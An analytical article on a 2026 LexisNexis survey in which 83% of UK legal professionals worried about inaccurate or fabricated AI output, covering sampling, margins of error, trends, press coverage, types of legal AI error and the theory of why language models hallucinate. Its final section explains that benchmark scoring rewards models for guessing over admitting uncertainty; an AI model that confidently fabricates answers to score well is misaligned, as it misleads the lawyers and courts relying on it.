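# The 2026 LexisNexis survey in which 83% of UK lawyers worried about AI errors

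## The survey: who asked, who answered and what was found

On 1 September 2026 the legal publisher LexisNexis released *Scaling up: The AI-dependent lawyer*, a short online report on its survey of 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom. Of these, 83% were concerned about inaccurate or fabricated output from artificial intelligence (AI), 94% used AI for legal work, and 10% considered themselves dependent on it to do their job. LexisNexis has surveyed UK lawyers about AI repeatedly since 2023, and this survey is the mid-2026 wave of that series.

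LexisNexis sells access to databases of cases, statutes and legal commentary and, increasingly, AI that works on them. Its main AI product searches the databases, summarises documents and drafts text. LexisNexis launched it in the UK in 2024 as Lexis+ AI and now markets it as Lexis+ with Protégé. The company is part of RELX, which also sells risk data, publishes scientific journals and runs trade exhibitions, and which had revenues of £9.6bn in 2025 according to RELX (2026). On an investor call in July 2026, RELX's chief executive, Erik Engstrom, said that legal revenue was growing at an underlying 10% and that about 90% of the value of new sales came from the AI platform (transcribed in RELX's *Half Year Results 2026*, 2026). Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis posts fastest growth in its history, powered by AI products* (2026) reported that LexisNexis had revenue of £959m in the same half-year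 and 15 generative AI products under the Protégé name.

The company therefore has a stake in what the survey appears to show. Engstrom described the product to investors as "trusted legal AI" built on verified content, and the survey report opens with the claim that trust in AI starts with the legal sources behind it. LexisNexis has made a similar case in an advertisement feature, Economist Enterprise's *The burden of proof*, in which LexisNexis's chief technology officer, Greg Dickason, worries that lawyers may stop questioning AI much as drivers stopped questioning navigation apps. This stake doesn't make the percentages wrong, but it is a reason to separate them from the commentary around them. For instance, LexisNexis infers from the 83% that lawyers doubt "the quality of the underlying source material". No published answer supports that inference, and a respondent could trust a law report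 completely and still expect the AI to misread it.

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that writes text by predicting what comes next. A hallucination is false or invented output that the system states as fact, such as a court case that never took place. General AI tools are made for any use, while legal AI tools are built for lawyers and usually connect to a legal database. *The AI Culture Clash* (Brown, 2025) reports that in the August 2025 wave, 51% of lawyers used legal AI tools and the other 49% relied solely on general ones. Dylan Brown edits the survey reports for LexisNexis. His mid-2026 report does not break down the 83% by type of tool, so the concern may be about general tools like ChatGPT, legal products like LexisNexis' own, or both.

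### Who answered

*What's the difference between a barrister and a solicitor* (Reed, 2026) describes England and Wales as having a "split" system, in which different types of lawyer do different work and neither main type outranks the other. Solicitors mainly do legal work outside court and barristers mainly appear in court, according to the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law, though there are exceptions on both sides. In Scotland, the equivalent of a barrister is an advocate. Barristers, known collectively as the Bar, also write specialist opinions, and most are self-employed, according to the Bar Standards Board's *Practising barristers*. England and Wales have nearly 18,500 practising barristers (Bar Standards Board, *Business Plan 2026/27*, 2026) and 176,440 solicitors (Solicitors Regulation Authority, *Population of solicitors in England and Wales*). Many solicitors work in law firms,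 while others are in-house lawyers, employed by the organisation they advise.

The mid-2026 respondents came from large, medium and small law firms, in-house teams, the public sector, the Bar and universities. LexisNexis calls them both "lawyers" and "legal professionals". The second term is safer because earlier waves were not limited to lawyers. LexisNexis' *Generative AI and the future of the legal profession* describes its respondents as 1,175 "lawyers and legal support workers", who answered between 24 May and 6 June 2023 through the survey platforms Pollfish and Forsta. Its *Lawyers cross into the new era of generative AI* uses the same phrase for the 1,225 people who responded between 3 and 19 January 2024, as does its *Fast law* for the 803 who responded in August and September 2024. Support workers would normally include paralegals and legal secretaries. The number of support workers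 in each of those waves is unknown.

The phrase had disappeared by the survey wave of December 2025 to January 2026. A note in LexisNexis' *Integrating AI into legal workflows* describes the respondents as 848 "legal professionals", which could reflect a narrower sample or just a new label. The note also places them in the UK and Ireland, although the body of the report calls them UK legal professionals. The "543 UK legal professionals" in the mid-2026 survey may likewise include some people in Ireland, or some who are not lawyers.

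Even these notes, a sentence or two long, contain more than LexisNexis published about the latest wave. The mid-2026 report has no methodology section. It lacks:

- the questions as respondents saw them, and the dates on which they answered;
- the way LexisNexis found its respondents, and how many people it approached;
- any statement on weighting, the adjustment that makes each group count in proportion to its real size;
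- the number of respondents in each group, apart from a remark that "the base was small" for criminal lawyers.

How respondents were recruited is probably the most serious gap. If LexisNexis wrote to its own customers, the sample would lean towards people who already pay for legal databases and hear regularly from a company selling AI. A commercial panel would lean differently. Weighting matters most for the results on use, because 89% of in-house respondents used AI at least weekly, compared with only 52% of those at the Bar. Moving a tenth of the sample from the Bar to in-house teams would raise the overall figure for weekly use by 3.7 percentage points, even if nobody's behaviour changed. Concern about errors varies less across the groups for which LexisNexis gave figures, so the mix of respondents should affect the 83% figure less.

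LexisNexis has documented other surveys more fully. Its *International Legal Generative AI Report* (2023) breaks its 7,950 respondents into 3,752 lawyers, 1,239 law students and 2,959 consumers in four countries, names the survey platform, and explains which respondents each percentage refers to. Its Australian report, *Legal AI and the Future of the Legal Profession* (2026), has a section headed "Survey Methodology". The thin documentation of the UK series therefore looks like an editorial choice for a marketing publication.

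### What they answered

The table gives the main results. The three least common concerns come from Legal Futures' *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors*, a news story on the survey.

| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about AI | Inaccurate or fabricated information | 83% |
| | Leaks of confidential data | 53% |
| | Becoming too reliant on AI | 52% |
| | Declining quality of the respondent's work | 27% |
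| | Accidental bias | 21% |
| | More work to review | 9% |
| Use of AI for legal work | Any use | 94% |
| | At least once a week | 74% |
| | Every day | 34% |
| Dependence | Dependent on AI to do their job | 10% |

Among respondents, 81% felt more comfortable with AI tied to legal sources, and 77% thought AI was leading clients or the public to misinterpret the law.

The 94% includes many light users. Artificial Lawyer's *15% of Large Firm Lawyers ‘Now Dependent on AI’* (2026) adds that 32% used AI several times a week. With the 34% who used it daily, that leaves about 8% who used it once a week, 20% who used it less often and 6% who did not use it. Legal Futures set the 94% beside a figure of 11% for 2023, but the two are not directly comparable because the 11% counted only people who used generative AI at least once a month. Growth was still very large, as the share of lawyers using AI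 at least weekly in 2026 was almost seven times the share using it at least monthly three years earlier.

The percentages for the six concerns add up to 245%, so respondents could evidently choose several, and they chose about two and a half on average. It is unclear whether there was a limit. In the September 2024 wave, LexisNexis asked people to pick their top three business challenges, and an average of two and a half would be compatible with a similar cap here. If there was one, the 9% for extra reviewing would mean that few people ranked it among their worst problems, and many more might have chosen it if they had been allowed a fourth choice.

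The form of the question can greatly change the headline figure. In LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026), based on more than 1,000 legal professionals, 39% named inaccurate or fabricated output as their *biggest* concern. That is less than half the UK figure, but it does not necessarily mean that Australian lawyers are less worried. They could name only one concern, while UK respondents could select fabricated information along with data leaks and over-reliance.

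A tick also does not show how strongly a respondent feels. A barrister who has stopped using AI after a bad experience and a solicitor who regards errors as a routine nuisance count equally towards the 83%. LexisNexis did ask about strength in January 2024, when 59% of respondents had "some" concerns about generative AI, 26% had significant concerns and 6% had fundamental ones. It has not published a similar breakdown for mid-2026.

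### Whose errors the 83% had in mind

In the report, LexisNexis describes lawyers as "concerned about AI outputs", but in its press release of the same day, *Lawyer preference for AI grounded in legal sources rises to 81%* (2026), it writes that respondents "worry about lawyers relying on inaccurate or fabricated information". The second wording is about what lawyers do with the software's output rather than the output itself, and it may refer to lawyers other than the respondents.

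The survey's implications depend on whose errors respondents had in mind. A solicitor who looks up every citation and has never sent out a false one could truthfully say that she worries about lawyers relying on fabricated cases, thinking of her opponents or the trainees at her firm, and have no anxiety about her own work. If many respondents answered that way, there is little tension between the 83% who are concerned and the 94% who use AI. The tension is much greater if they were thinking of their own work.

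Press accounts do not resolve the ambiguity. Legal Cheek's *Hallucinations top lawyers' AI worry list, research finds* adopted the release's reading and applied it to the next item, reporting that 52% were wary of "lawyers" becoming too reliant on AI. Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* (2026) wrote that respondents were "concerned about relying on" false information, which leaves open whose reliance they meant. Legal Futures quoted two of the less popular options in the first person, including "my quality of work will decline", so at least part of the list was about the respondent's own practice. Without the questionnaire, it is impossible to tell whether the top item was too.

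The item also combines two complaints. "Inaccurate or fabricated" covers an invented case, which is a hallucination in the strict sense, and also a real statute summarised badly or a rule that Parliament has since changed. LexisNexis calls both "hallucinations" when it reports that the Bar is slightly more concerned about them (87%). A respondent who had never come across an invented case but found AI summaries sloppy would have had good reason to tick the same box.

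### How precise the figures are

Any sample differs somewhat from the population behind it by chance alone. For a percentage, the usual measure of that chance variation is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The reasoning behind it is short. Score each person 1 for "concerned" and 0 for "not concerned". Scores of this kind have a variance of p(1 − p), and the average over n people drawn independently has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, and about 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share.

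For the 83%, p(1 − p) is 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.1411. Dividing by 543 and taking the square root gives 0.0161, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about ±3.2 points, or roughly 80% to 86%. For the 10% who called themselves dependent, about 54 people, the same steps give ±2.5 points, or 7.5% to 12.5%. The size of the profession barely affects these margins because the 543 respondents are a tiny fraction of it.

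Smaller groups have much wider margins of error. If barristers' share of the sample matched their share of all solicitors and barristers in England and Wales, about 52 took part, and the margin on their 87% is around nine points. The four-point gap between barristers and the full sample could then easily be chance. LexisNexis also reports 86% for senior leaders against 82% for mid-level and junior staff. If everyone fell into one of those two groups, the overall figure of 83% implies that leaders were very roughly a quarter of the sample. The margin on the difference between the groups would then be about seven points, so that gap could easily be chance too.

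All these margins assume a random sample, and LexisNexis has published nothing to suggest that it drew one. People choose whether to answer a questionnaire about AI, and their choice may depend on what they think of AI. If lawyers who were concerned about errors were twice as likely to respond as those who were not, a true share of 71% would show up as 83%, an error almost four times the calculated margin. The bias could equally run the other way if AI enthusiasts were more likely to respond.

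This problem affects the two headline results very differently. If only half of lawyers were really concerned, they would have to have been nearly five times as likely to respond as the unconcerned to produce the 83% figure, which is hard to believe. It is reasonable to accept that a clear majority would choose this concern from a list, but unwise to rely on the exact figure. The result on dependence is less reliable, because if lawyers who felt dependent on AI were just twice as likely to respond, the true share would be about 5%, half of what LexisNexis reported.

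### How the press told it

LexisNexis headlined its release with the 81% who preferred AI grounded in legal sources, the result closest to what the company sells, rather than with the worry about errors. Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers increasingly prefer AI grounded in legal sources* (2026) followed the release closely. So did New Law Journal's *Lawyers demand AI they can trust, says report* (2026), but it combined two separate results by reporting that four out of five lawyers had highlighted fabricated information and also wanted grounded AI. The published percentages show only that at least 64% of respondents gave both answers, though the true overlap may well be higher.

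Legal Futures and Legal Cheek led with the worry about errors. Today's Conveyancer's *AI now 'firmly mainstream' and used by 94% of lawyers* led with how many lawyers used AI and put the 10% who depended on it second. Artificial Lawyer led with dependence, using the highest figure available, the 15% in large firms. It also said that a notable number of lawyers "could not do their work without it", a stronger statement than LexisNexis attributed to respondents. LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) went further the same day. Its headline called these lawyers "officially dependent" on AI and its summary said they admitted to being "completely dependent", though neither adverb appears in the LexisNexis report.

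## Whether lawyers' worry has grown

In its mid-2026 report, LexisNexis presents the 83% as an increase from the beginning of 2024, when it says 57% of lawyers were concerned about AI outputs. It infers from the increase that using AI tools "has done little to alleviate concerns". Legal Futures focused its headline on the increase, and Legal Cheek wrote that the figure had "climbed sharply".

LexisNexis described different things in the first and last of the five waves below. The increase of 26 percentage points in two and a half years compares only those two waves, so lawyers may not have changed their minds that much.

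| Wave | Respondents | What the figure describes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1,225, UK | Hallucinations as one of the biggest hurdles to adopting generative AI | 57% |
| August–September 2024 | 803, UK and Ireland | Concern about inaccurate or fabricated information from "public-access" AI platforms | 76% |
| August 2025 | Over 700, UK | Concern about relying on inaccurate information from AI tools | 77% |
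| December 2025–January 2026 | 848, UK and Ireland | Concern about inaccurate or fabricated AI outputs | 82% |
| Mid-2026 | 543, UK | Concern about inaccurate or fabricated information | 83% |

The August 2025 figure comes from a blog post about that survey wave, LexisNexis' *Why legal AI doesn’t need to be perfect to be powerful* (2025). It may be off by one percentage point, since the post gives 71% on another question where the mid-2026 report gives 70% for the same period. LexisNexis' *Two-thirds of UK Lawyers Now Use AI, Yet Firm Culture Slows Progress* (2025) reports that 46% of lawyers used AI in an earlier wave, in January 2025. The company's later reports cite that wave's results on billing and careers but not on errors.

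LexisNexis could have compared the 83% who worried about AI errors with more recent results than it did. Its press release compares the new result on grounded AI with those from January 2026 and the previous summer. The same comparison for errors would have shown a much less dramatic change, from 77% in the summer to 82% in January and 83% in the new survey.

### What the 57% measured

In January 2024, LexisNexis wrote that the biggest hurdles to adopting generative AI were content hallucinations (57%), security concerns (55%) and the technology not being trustworthy enough (55%). It reused quotations from the same report in an article titled *Lawyers' biggest barriers to AI adoption*.

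Lawyers can worry about AI errors without finding them a hurdle to using AI. A solicitor who drafts with ChatGPT every day and looks up each case it cites is concerned about fabrication, but has adopted AI anyway. She would be among the 83% who were worried, but could truthfully have stayed out of the 57% who called it a hurdle.

The January 2024 wave asked directly about concern, and only 10% of respondents said they had no concerns about using generative AI. A Law Gazette article likewise said an early LexisNexis survey showed that 90% of lawyers had concerns about the technology. Some of them may not have been thinking of errors, so 90% is the upper limit for the share concerned about errors in January 2024. If everyone who called hallucinations a hurdle was also concerned about them, the lower limit is 57%. The share was 83% in mid-2026, so the change could be anything from a rise of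 26 percentage points to a fall of seven.

LexisNexis also seems to have worded the general question the same way in mid-2023 and January 2024, which allows a rare comparison. It described the two sets of answers as "almost identical", although the share of respondents using generative AI at least monthly had risen from 11% to 26%. Asking the same question again in 2026 would have been the simplest way to find out whether worry had grown.

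If LexisNexis asked about hurdles again today, probably fewer than 57% of lawyers would name hallucinations, because only 6% of the mid-2026 respondents did not use AI at all. Hallucinations may well keep lawyers from using AI for particular jobs, but they can hardly be keeping more than half of the profession from adopting it.

The timing of the increase also points to the wording. Of the 26 points, 19 appeared between January and September 2024, when the published description changed from a hurdle to a concern. The other seven took almost two years. Nervousness about accuracy may even have been easing in 2024. Between July 2023 and January 2024, the share of in-house teams that expected their outside law firms to use generative AI fell from 70% to 57%. Mark Smith, LexisNexis's director of strategic markets, suspected that the main reason was accuracy and the fear of wrong advice. LexisNexis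 reported that the share was back up to 71% by September 2024. If Smith was right about the fall, the recovery suggests that the fear faded in the same eight months in which the figure for errors jumped.

The rise from 57% to 83% is not a safe basis for concluding that lawyers' worry has grown, because the two figures come from different questions. The answers on security show the problem. In January 2024, 55% called security a hurdle, and in mid-2026, 53% were concerned about leaks of confidential data. Those questions also differ, and treating the answers as a trend would imply that worry about confidentiality fell slightly while lawyers began putting far more of their work through AI.

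### The four later waves

The published figures from September 2024 onwards all measure concern, but the first, 76%, covers only "public-access" platforms, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that are open to anyone, rather than subscription products for lawyers. Samuel Pitchford, a solicitor at Pembrokeshire County Council, told LexisNexis in early 2024 that his team avoided generative AI for research because of hallucinations, but that he expected closed tools trained on legal material to hallucinate less. Someone with his views might be concerned about public tools but fairly relaxed about AI in general. If many lawyers thought this way, 76% would be too high as a starting point, and the true rise since 2024 would be larger than seven points.

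The restriction to public tools may also exist only in the write-up. A caption in the same report refers simply to "relying on fabricated information (hallucinations)". LexisNexis's Australian survey of 2025 has an item about "relying on inaccurate or fabricated information (hallucinations)", next to items on leaks, over-reliance, accidental bias and declining quality that closely match the British list. The write-ups of August 2025 and mid-2026 also mention relying on false information. My best guess is that all four waves used the same item and an editor paraphrased it differently each time. Such an item would also not specify who relies on the information, which may be how "lawyers" came into the 2026 press release.

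Suppose, then, that the four questions were alike and that each sample was random. The margin-of-error calculation for one percentage extends easily to the difference between two. Chance pushes each sample up or down independently of the other, so the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents.

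The standard error of the change from 82% to 83% is √(0.82 × 0.18/848 + 0.83 × 0.17/543) = 0.0208, or about 2.1 percentage points. The one-point rise is therefore about half a standard error. If lawyers' views had not changed, there would still be more than a 60% chance that two samples of these sizes would differ by at least one point.

For the change from 76% to 83%, the first term becomes 0.76 × 0.24/803, or 0.000227, and the standard error is about 2.2 points. The seven-point rise is therefore 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 500 pairs of samples, and the 95% range for the true rise is roughly three to eleven points.

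By the same formula, the gap between 57% and 83% is about 12 standard errors, so of the three gaps it is by far the least likely to be due to sampling error alone. But asking a different question can also produce a gap of any size, which the formula doesn't account for.

Most of the seven-point rise seems to have come in a single step between August 2025 and the following winter. Concern was at 76% and 77% in the two earlier waves and at 82% and 83% in the two later ones. Pooling each pair gives a difference of about six points, or four standard errors. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because a dividing line chosen after seeing the figures tends to fall where the gap is largest.

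### How much of the rise is real

The figure could have risen seven points without any lawyer becoming more worried, for example because the mix of respondents changed. The September 2024 sample included support workers. If later samples left them out, and if support workers worry less about invented cases than the lawyers who sign the documents, the figure would have gone up. But the difference between the two groups would have to be large to explain the whole rise. If a fifth of the earlier respondents were support workers, only about 53% of them could have been concerned, compared with 82% of the lawyers.

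A different mix of lawyers in the sample explains less. In August 2025, 81% of barristers and 75% of public sector lawyers were concerned about relying on inaccurate information, according to LexisNexis' *The Bar faces an AI culture clash* and *Public sector lawyers face an AI culture clash*. Given that six-point gap, moving 10% of all respondents from the public sector to the Bar would raise the overall figure by only 0.6 points.

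Differences in willingness to respond are harder to dismiss as an explanation for the rise. If 76% of lawyers were concerned in both years, but in 2026 concerned lawyers were about one and a half times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones, the 2026 figure would still be 83%. An invitation that mentioned trust in AI might be enough to cause that difference in response. The samples may also be less informative than random ones of the same size, as often happens when a pollster weights the answers or recruits respondents in clusters. If each sample was only as informative as a random one 40% of its size, the rise since September 2024 would barely pass the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

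A modest rise in worry since the autumn of 2024 is plausible, because the four figures never fall, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and lawyers had more opportunity to see AI make mistakes in 2026 than in 2024. If the questions were alike, three to eleven points is a reasonable estimate of the size of the rise. There is no good evidence that worry was ever as low as 57%, and no evidence that it rose in the first half of 2026, when the figure moved by one point.

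The share of lawyers who both use AI regularly and worry about it has at least doubled, however the January 2024 survey worded its question about worry. In that survey, only 26% of respondents used generative AI at least once a month, so no more than 26% could have been regular users who worried. In mid-2026, 74% used AI every week and 83% were concerned about errors. Even if all of the 17% who were unconcerned used AI weekly, 57% of respondents were weekly users who worried. Most worried lawyers were not regular users of generative AI in early 2024, but by mid-2026 most were.

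### The other concerns

LexisNexis published figures for three other concerns in both September 2024 and mid-2026.

| Concern | September 2024 | Mid-2026 | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or fabricated information | 76% | 83% | +3.2 |
| Becoming too reliant on AI | 50% | 52% | +0.7 |
| Leaks of confidential data | 49% | 53% | +1.4 |
| Accidental bias | 43% | 21% | −8.9 |

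Worry about over-reliance and confidentiality hardly changed, and chance could explain both changes. In September 2024, LexisNexis called over-reliance "a growing concern" as use increased. Use has more than doubled since then, from 41% to 94%, while worry about over-reliance has risen two points.

The fall in concern about bias is the largest change in the table, and LexisNexis does not comment on it in the mid-2026 report. Lawyers may have found that bias matters little when they use AI to summarise a judgment or draft a contract, however much it matters in hiring or policing. They may also have discussed bias less as stories about fake cases drew more attention.

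Concern about bias halved while concern about errors rose. If the 2026 survey had simply attracted more anxious people, they should have ticked more boxes of every kind, including the one for bias. Whatever raised the figure for errors therefore seems to have been fairly specific to errors.

That argument would be weaker if respondents could pick only three concerns, as they could with business challenges in September 2024, because picking one could mean leaving out another. The total for the four concerns in the table barely changed, from 218 ticks per 100 respondents in 2024 to 209 in 2026, while bias lost 22 and the other three together gained 13. Under a limit, a lawyer who stopped caring about bias might have picked fabricated information instead, without being any more worried about it than before. LexisNexis could show whether there was a limit by publishing the questionnaire.

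### Barristers and senior lawyers

The extra concern among barristers (87%) and senior leaders (86%, against 82% for their juniors) could easily be chance, given the likely size of these groups. Picking out the highest of several groups also tends to exaggerate differences. If the survey's seven types of workplace were equally concerned and had about 78 members each, the highest group would on average still be about five points above the overall figure by chance, compared with the Bar's four-point lead.

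Barristers had the same four-point lead in August 2025, at 81% against 77% for all respondents. A repeated result deserves more weight than a single one. But if barristers made up about a tenth of each sample, the two leads together amount to only about 1.2 standard errors, and the six-point rise among barristers between the two waves amounts to about 0.9.

The figures for separate groups may also contain mistakes. In the Bar edition of the August 2025 results, LexisNexis states that all barristers using AI preferred tools built for legal work, and directly below that almost half had invested in such tools. Both could be true, but the public sector edition uses the same "almost half" caption for a preference of 47%. LexisNexis also says in the public sector edition that more than four in five public sector lawyers used AI or planned to, but then gives 43% for users and a quarter for those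 with plans, which adds up to about 68%. The Bar edition also gives 43% for users, so LexisNexis may have copied the number from one edition into the other.

The gap might be real for senior leaders, who answer for other people's work as well as their own. A partner can be held responsible for a fabricated case that a trainee put into a document. Senior leaders were also more likely than juniors to use AI for drafting (62% against 51%), so avoiding AI would not explain a higher level of worry.

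### Surveys elsewhere

The UK figures are hardest to reconcile with LexisNexis's Australian survey. In 2025, 39.3% of the 1,037 legal practitioners it surveyed selected reliance on inaccurate or fabricated information as a concern, compared with 77% in the UK that August. LexisNexis ran both surveys and used nearly the same items. A smaller share of Australian lawyers were using generative AI or planning to (69%, against 82% in the UK in September 2024), but that gap is only about a third the size of the gap in concern.

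Australian respondents could choose more than one concern, although the "biggest concern" wording in LexisNexis's February 2026 summary suggests otherwise. The percentages for the six concerns on the Australian list add up to 202%, so respondents chose about two each on average, compared with about two and a half in the UK. That difference is too small to explain why the Australian figure is half the UK one.

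The Australian answers are strikingly even, with the six concerns ranging only from 28% to 39%, while the six British ones range from 9% to 83%. Between 44% and 48% of Australian respondents also agreed with each of five benefits of AI, and 49% agreed that they would consider leaving an employer that failed to embrace it, compared with 16% in the UK in the same year. A fair number of respondents probably clicked through without much thought, though Australian lawyers may really be that evenly divided. Clicking through pulls high percentages down and low ones up, so if it happened, 39% understates the worry of those who answered carefully.

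The survey's method could have contributed to this. LexisNexis discloses that participation was voluntary and online, that it distributed the questionnaire in phases, and that it added questions after the survey had begun, so the number of respondents varies by question. This matters for the British series because two surveys from one publisher, with almost the same list of concerns, can differ by 38 points, which is more than the whole rise LexisNexis reports between 2024 and 2026.

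In Australia, large firms were the most concerned about errors (46.7%), followed by government departments (41.5%). Small firms were more likely to name accidental bias (41.4%), a concern that had fallen to 21% in the UK by 2026.

LexisNexis also polled 1,715 practising legal professionals across the Asia-Pacific. *AI's next test for APAC law firms* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 94% of them used AI, the same share as in the UK, and lists reliability, privacy and disconnected workflows as issues that still affect how well lawyers can use it. In mainland China, LexisNexis surveyed 411 people and released the results in September 2026. According to Caixin's *律商联讯调研中国内地律师* (2026), 99% used AI at work and more than 60% were worried about data and hallucination risks. That is some way below the British 83%, even though 45% of the Chinese respondents relied on general AI tools alone. But the Chinese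 figure covers two risks at once, and a 20-point difference between questionnaires means little when the Australian one produced a difference twice as large.

Law360, a legal news service that LexisNexis owns, included AI in a survey of UK lawyers' job satisfaction. Law360's *How UK Lawyers Are Responding to AI* describes them as split over the technology's role in the legal industry, with more enthusiasm at larger firms and at firms that encourage and train people to use it. In the LexisNexis survey, lawyers at large firms were also among the heavier users. The split does not contradict the 83% figure, because lawyers can be enthusiastic about AI's role and still worry about its accuracy.

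Morae, which sells services to legal departments, surveyed 850 senior legal professionals around the world and found that only 33% trusted the results of AI-assisted legal work (*Only 33% of Legal Professionals Trust the Results of AI-Assisted Legal Work*, 2026). The company blames flawed implementation rather than the technology, but it has a commercial interest in that explanation because it helps clients with implementation. All of these surveys come from companies that sell to lawyers, so none is an independent check on the British trend.

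Morae's result is consistent with widespread concern about errors, but a lawyer can trust AI-assisted work and still be concerned about inaccurate or fabricated information. If the British respondents had answered Morae's question as its own sample did, at least 16% of them would have held both views. They could distrust an AI draft but trust the finished work because it normally includes a lawyer's own corrections.

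## What counts as an AI error in legal work, and how it arises

In the LexisNexis survey, 83% of respondents chose inaccurate or fabricated information as a concern. This category covers several kinds of mistake. Some take a minute to find, but a careful lawyer can miss others even after reading the whole document.

| Error | Example | What a reader must do to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A filing cites "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | Look up the case |
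| False quotation | A motion quotes a sentence that does not appear in the judgment | Search the full text of the judgment |
| Unsupported proposition | A brief cites a real defamation case for a rule that the court never discussed | Read the case and understand it |
| Law that is out of date or from the wrong jurisdiction | A letter tells a couple in England that they must blame one spouse or live apart before they can divorce, which stopped being true in 2022 | Find out whether the rule still applies, and where |
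| Omitted authority | A barrister's written argument leaves out a Court of Appeal ruling against her client | Research the question afresh |

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found the first three examples in American court filings. A fabricated citation is the easiest to catch, but it is harder to spot when it combines the name of one real case with the reference for another. In one filing, the reference for a case called Tinch led to Dolberry v. Jakob, so a reader who checked only that the reference worked would have missed the error. A false quotation takes longer to find, particularly if it differs from the original by only a word or two.

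An unsupported proposition is more dangerous than an invented case because the cited case exists and may even be about the right subject. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends reading the case carefully to catch this error, and using a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case, to find decisions that a higher court has overturned. Errors of jurisdiction can be subtler still. English law normally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return, but Scots law has no such requirement, so an accurate statement of either rule would be wrong in a letter about the other jurisdiction.

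Checking what is on the page does not reveal an omission. Every sentence in the barrister's argument might be true and every citation genuine, yet she would have failed in her duty to put the relevant rulings before the court. Respondents may not have counted omissions as inaccurate or fabricated information, so the 83% figure is weak evidence of how much lawyers worry about them.

Software has similar trouble with the subtler errors. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from real appeal briefs and had AI models look for them. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, found 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misrepresented cases and 53% of the wrong page numbers. In earlier results from the same project, reported in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, it found every non-existent citation and 84.4% of the errors overall.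 Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0%. Together, the last two figures imply that only about two in five of its warnings were correct.

### How a language model produces a false citation

During its initial training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of existing text, and the training software adjusts it to make the actual next word more probable. Legal text contains a huge number of citations in a few standard formats. A modern English citation gives the parties' names, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a serial number, always in that order, so the format is easy to learn.

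The serial number is much harder to get right because nothing about a dispute predicts it. The model can do so reliably only if it has learned that particular case. Its training text will have included many mentions of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 decision behind the modern law of negligence, but may have mentioned an ordinary boundary dispute once or not at all.

Suppose a solicitor asks for a case on a narrow point about boundaries. Because the request calls for a citation, the model gives most of the probability to words that look like one, and the software picks a name, a year and a number in turn. The model then uses those words to predict the rest of its answer, so an invented case can have a matching summary and quotation. Parts of a false citation may be real. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one AI-generated citation was to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but 995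 F.2d 348 is the reference for Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of these errors. They start from the idea that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of true statements that a model might write and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| for the number in each. Now set a test in which half the items are true statements from the training source and half are random false ones. Count the model as judging a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Then

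share of false statements in its writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's writing and how often they appear in the training source.

The proof uses the fact that twice the error rate on the test equals the share of true text that the model puts below the threshold plus the share of all false statements that it puts above. The model writes each of those false statements with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so they make up at least the second share of its writing. The first share is within δ of the probability that the model writes something below the threshold. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and false statements account for the rest.

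A case reference has one right answer and a vast number of wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Initial training also keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions simply by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that can't tell the right reference from a wrong one will therefore write wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues also show why rare facts are the problem. Their argument uses an idea of Alan Turing's, that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. With at least 99% probability,

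error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. If 20% of the facts of some type appear only once, a model fresh from initial training should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The bound is weak for small collections, since the term with N takes off 12 percentage points when there are a million examples, but only 1.5 when there are 100 million.

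This theorem assumes that knowing the right answer to one question doesn't help answer another. That is nearly true of serial numbers but not of the content of judgments, because a model can partly infer what a court decided from related cases. The theorem therefore explains fabricated citations better than it explains unsupported propositions.

Bar exam results fit the idea that models make more errors with rarely quoted sources. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every statute and precedent that several older models mentioned in their answers. Of the precedents, 66.9% were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. There are far fewer statutes than judgments, and lawyers quote the main statutes constantly.

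### Why models guess, and what critics can say

After initial training, developers train the model further to give useful answers and measure its progress on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests encourage models to keep guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 30% chance of getting a citation right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

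They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model with confidence p, answering then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a model with 30% confidence would lose six points on average by guessing.

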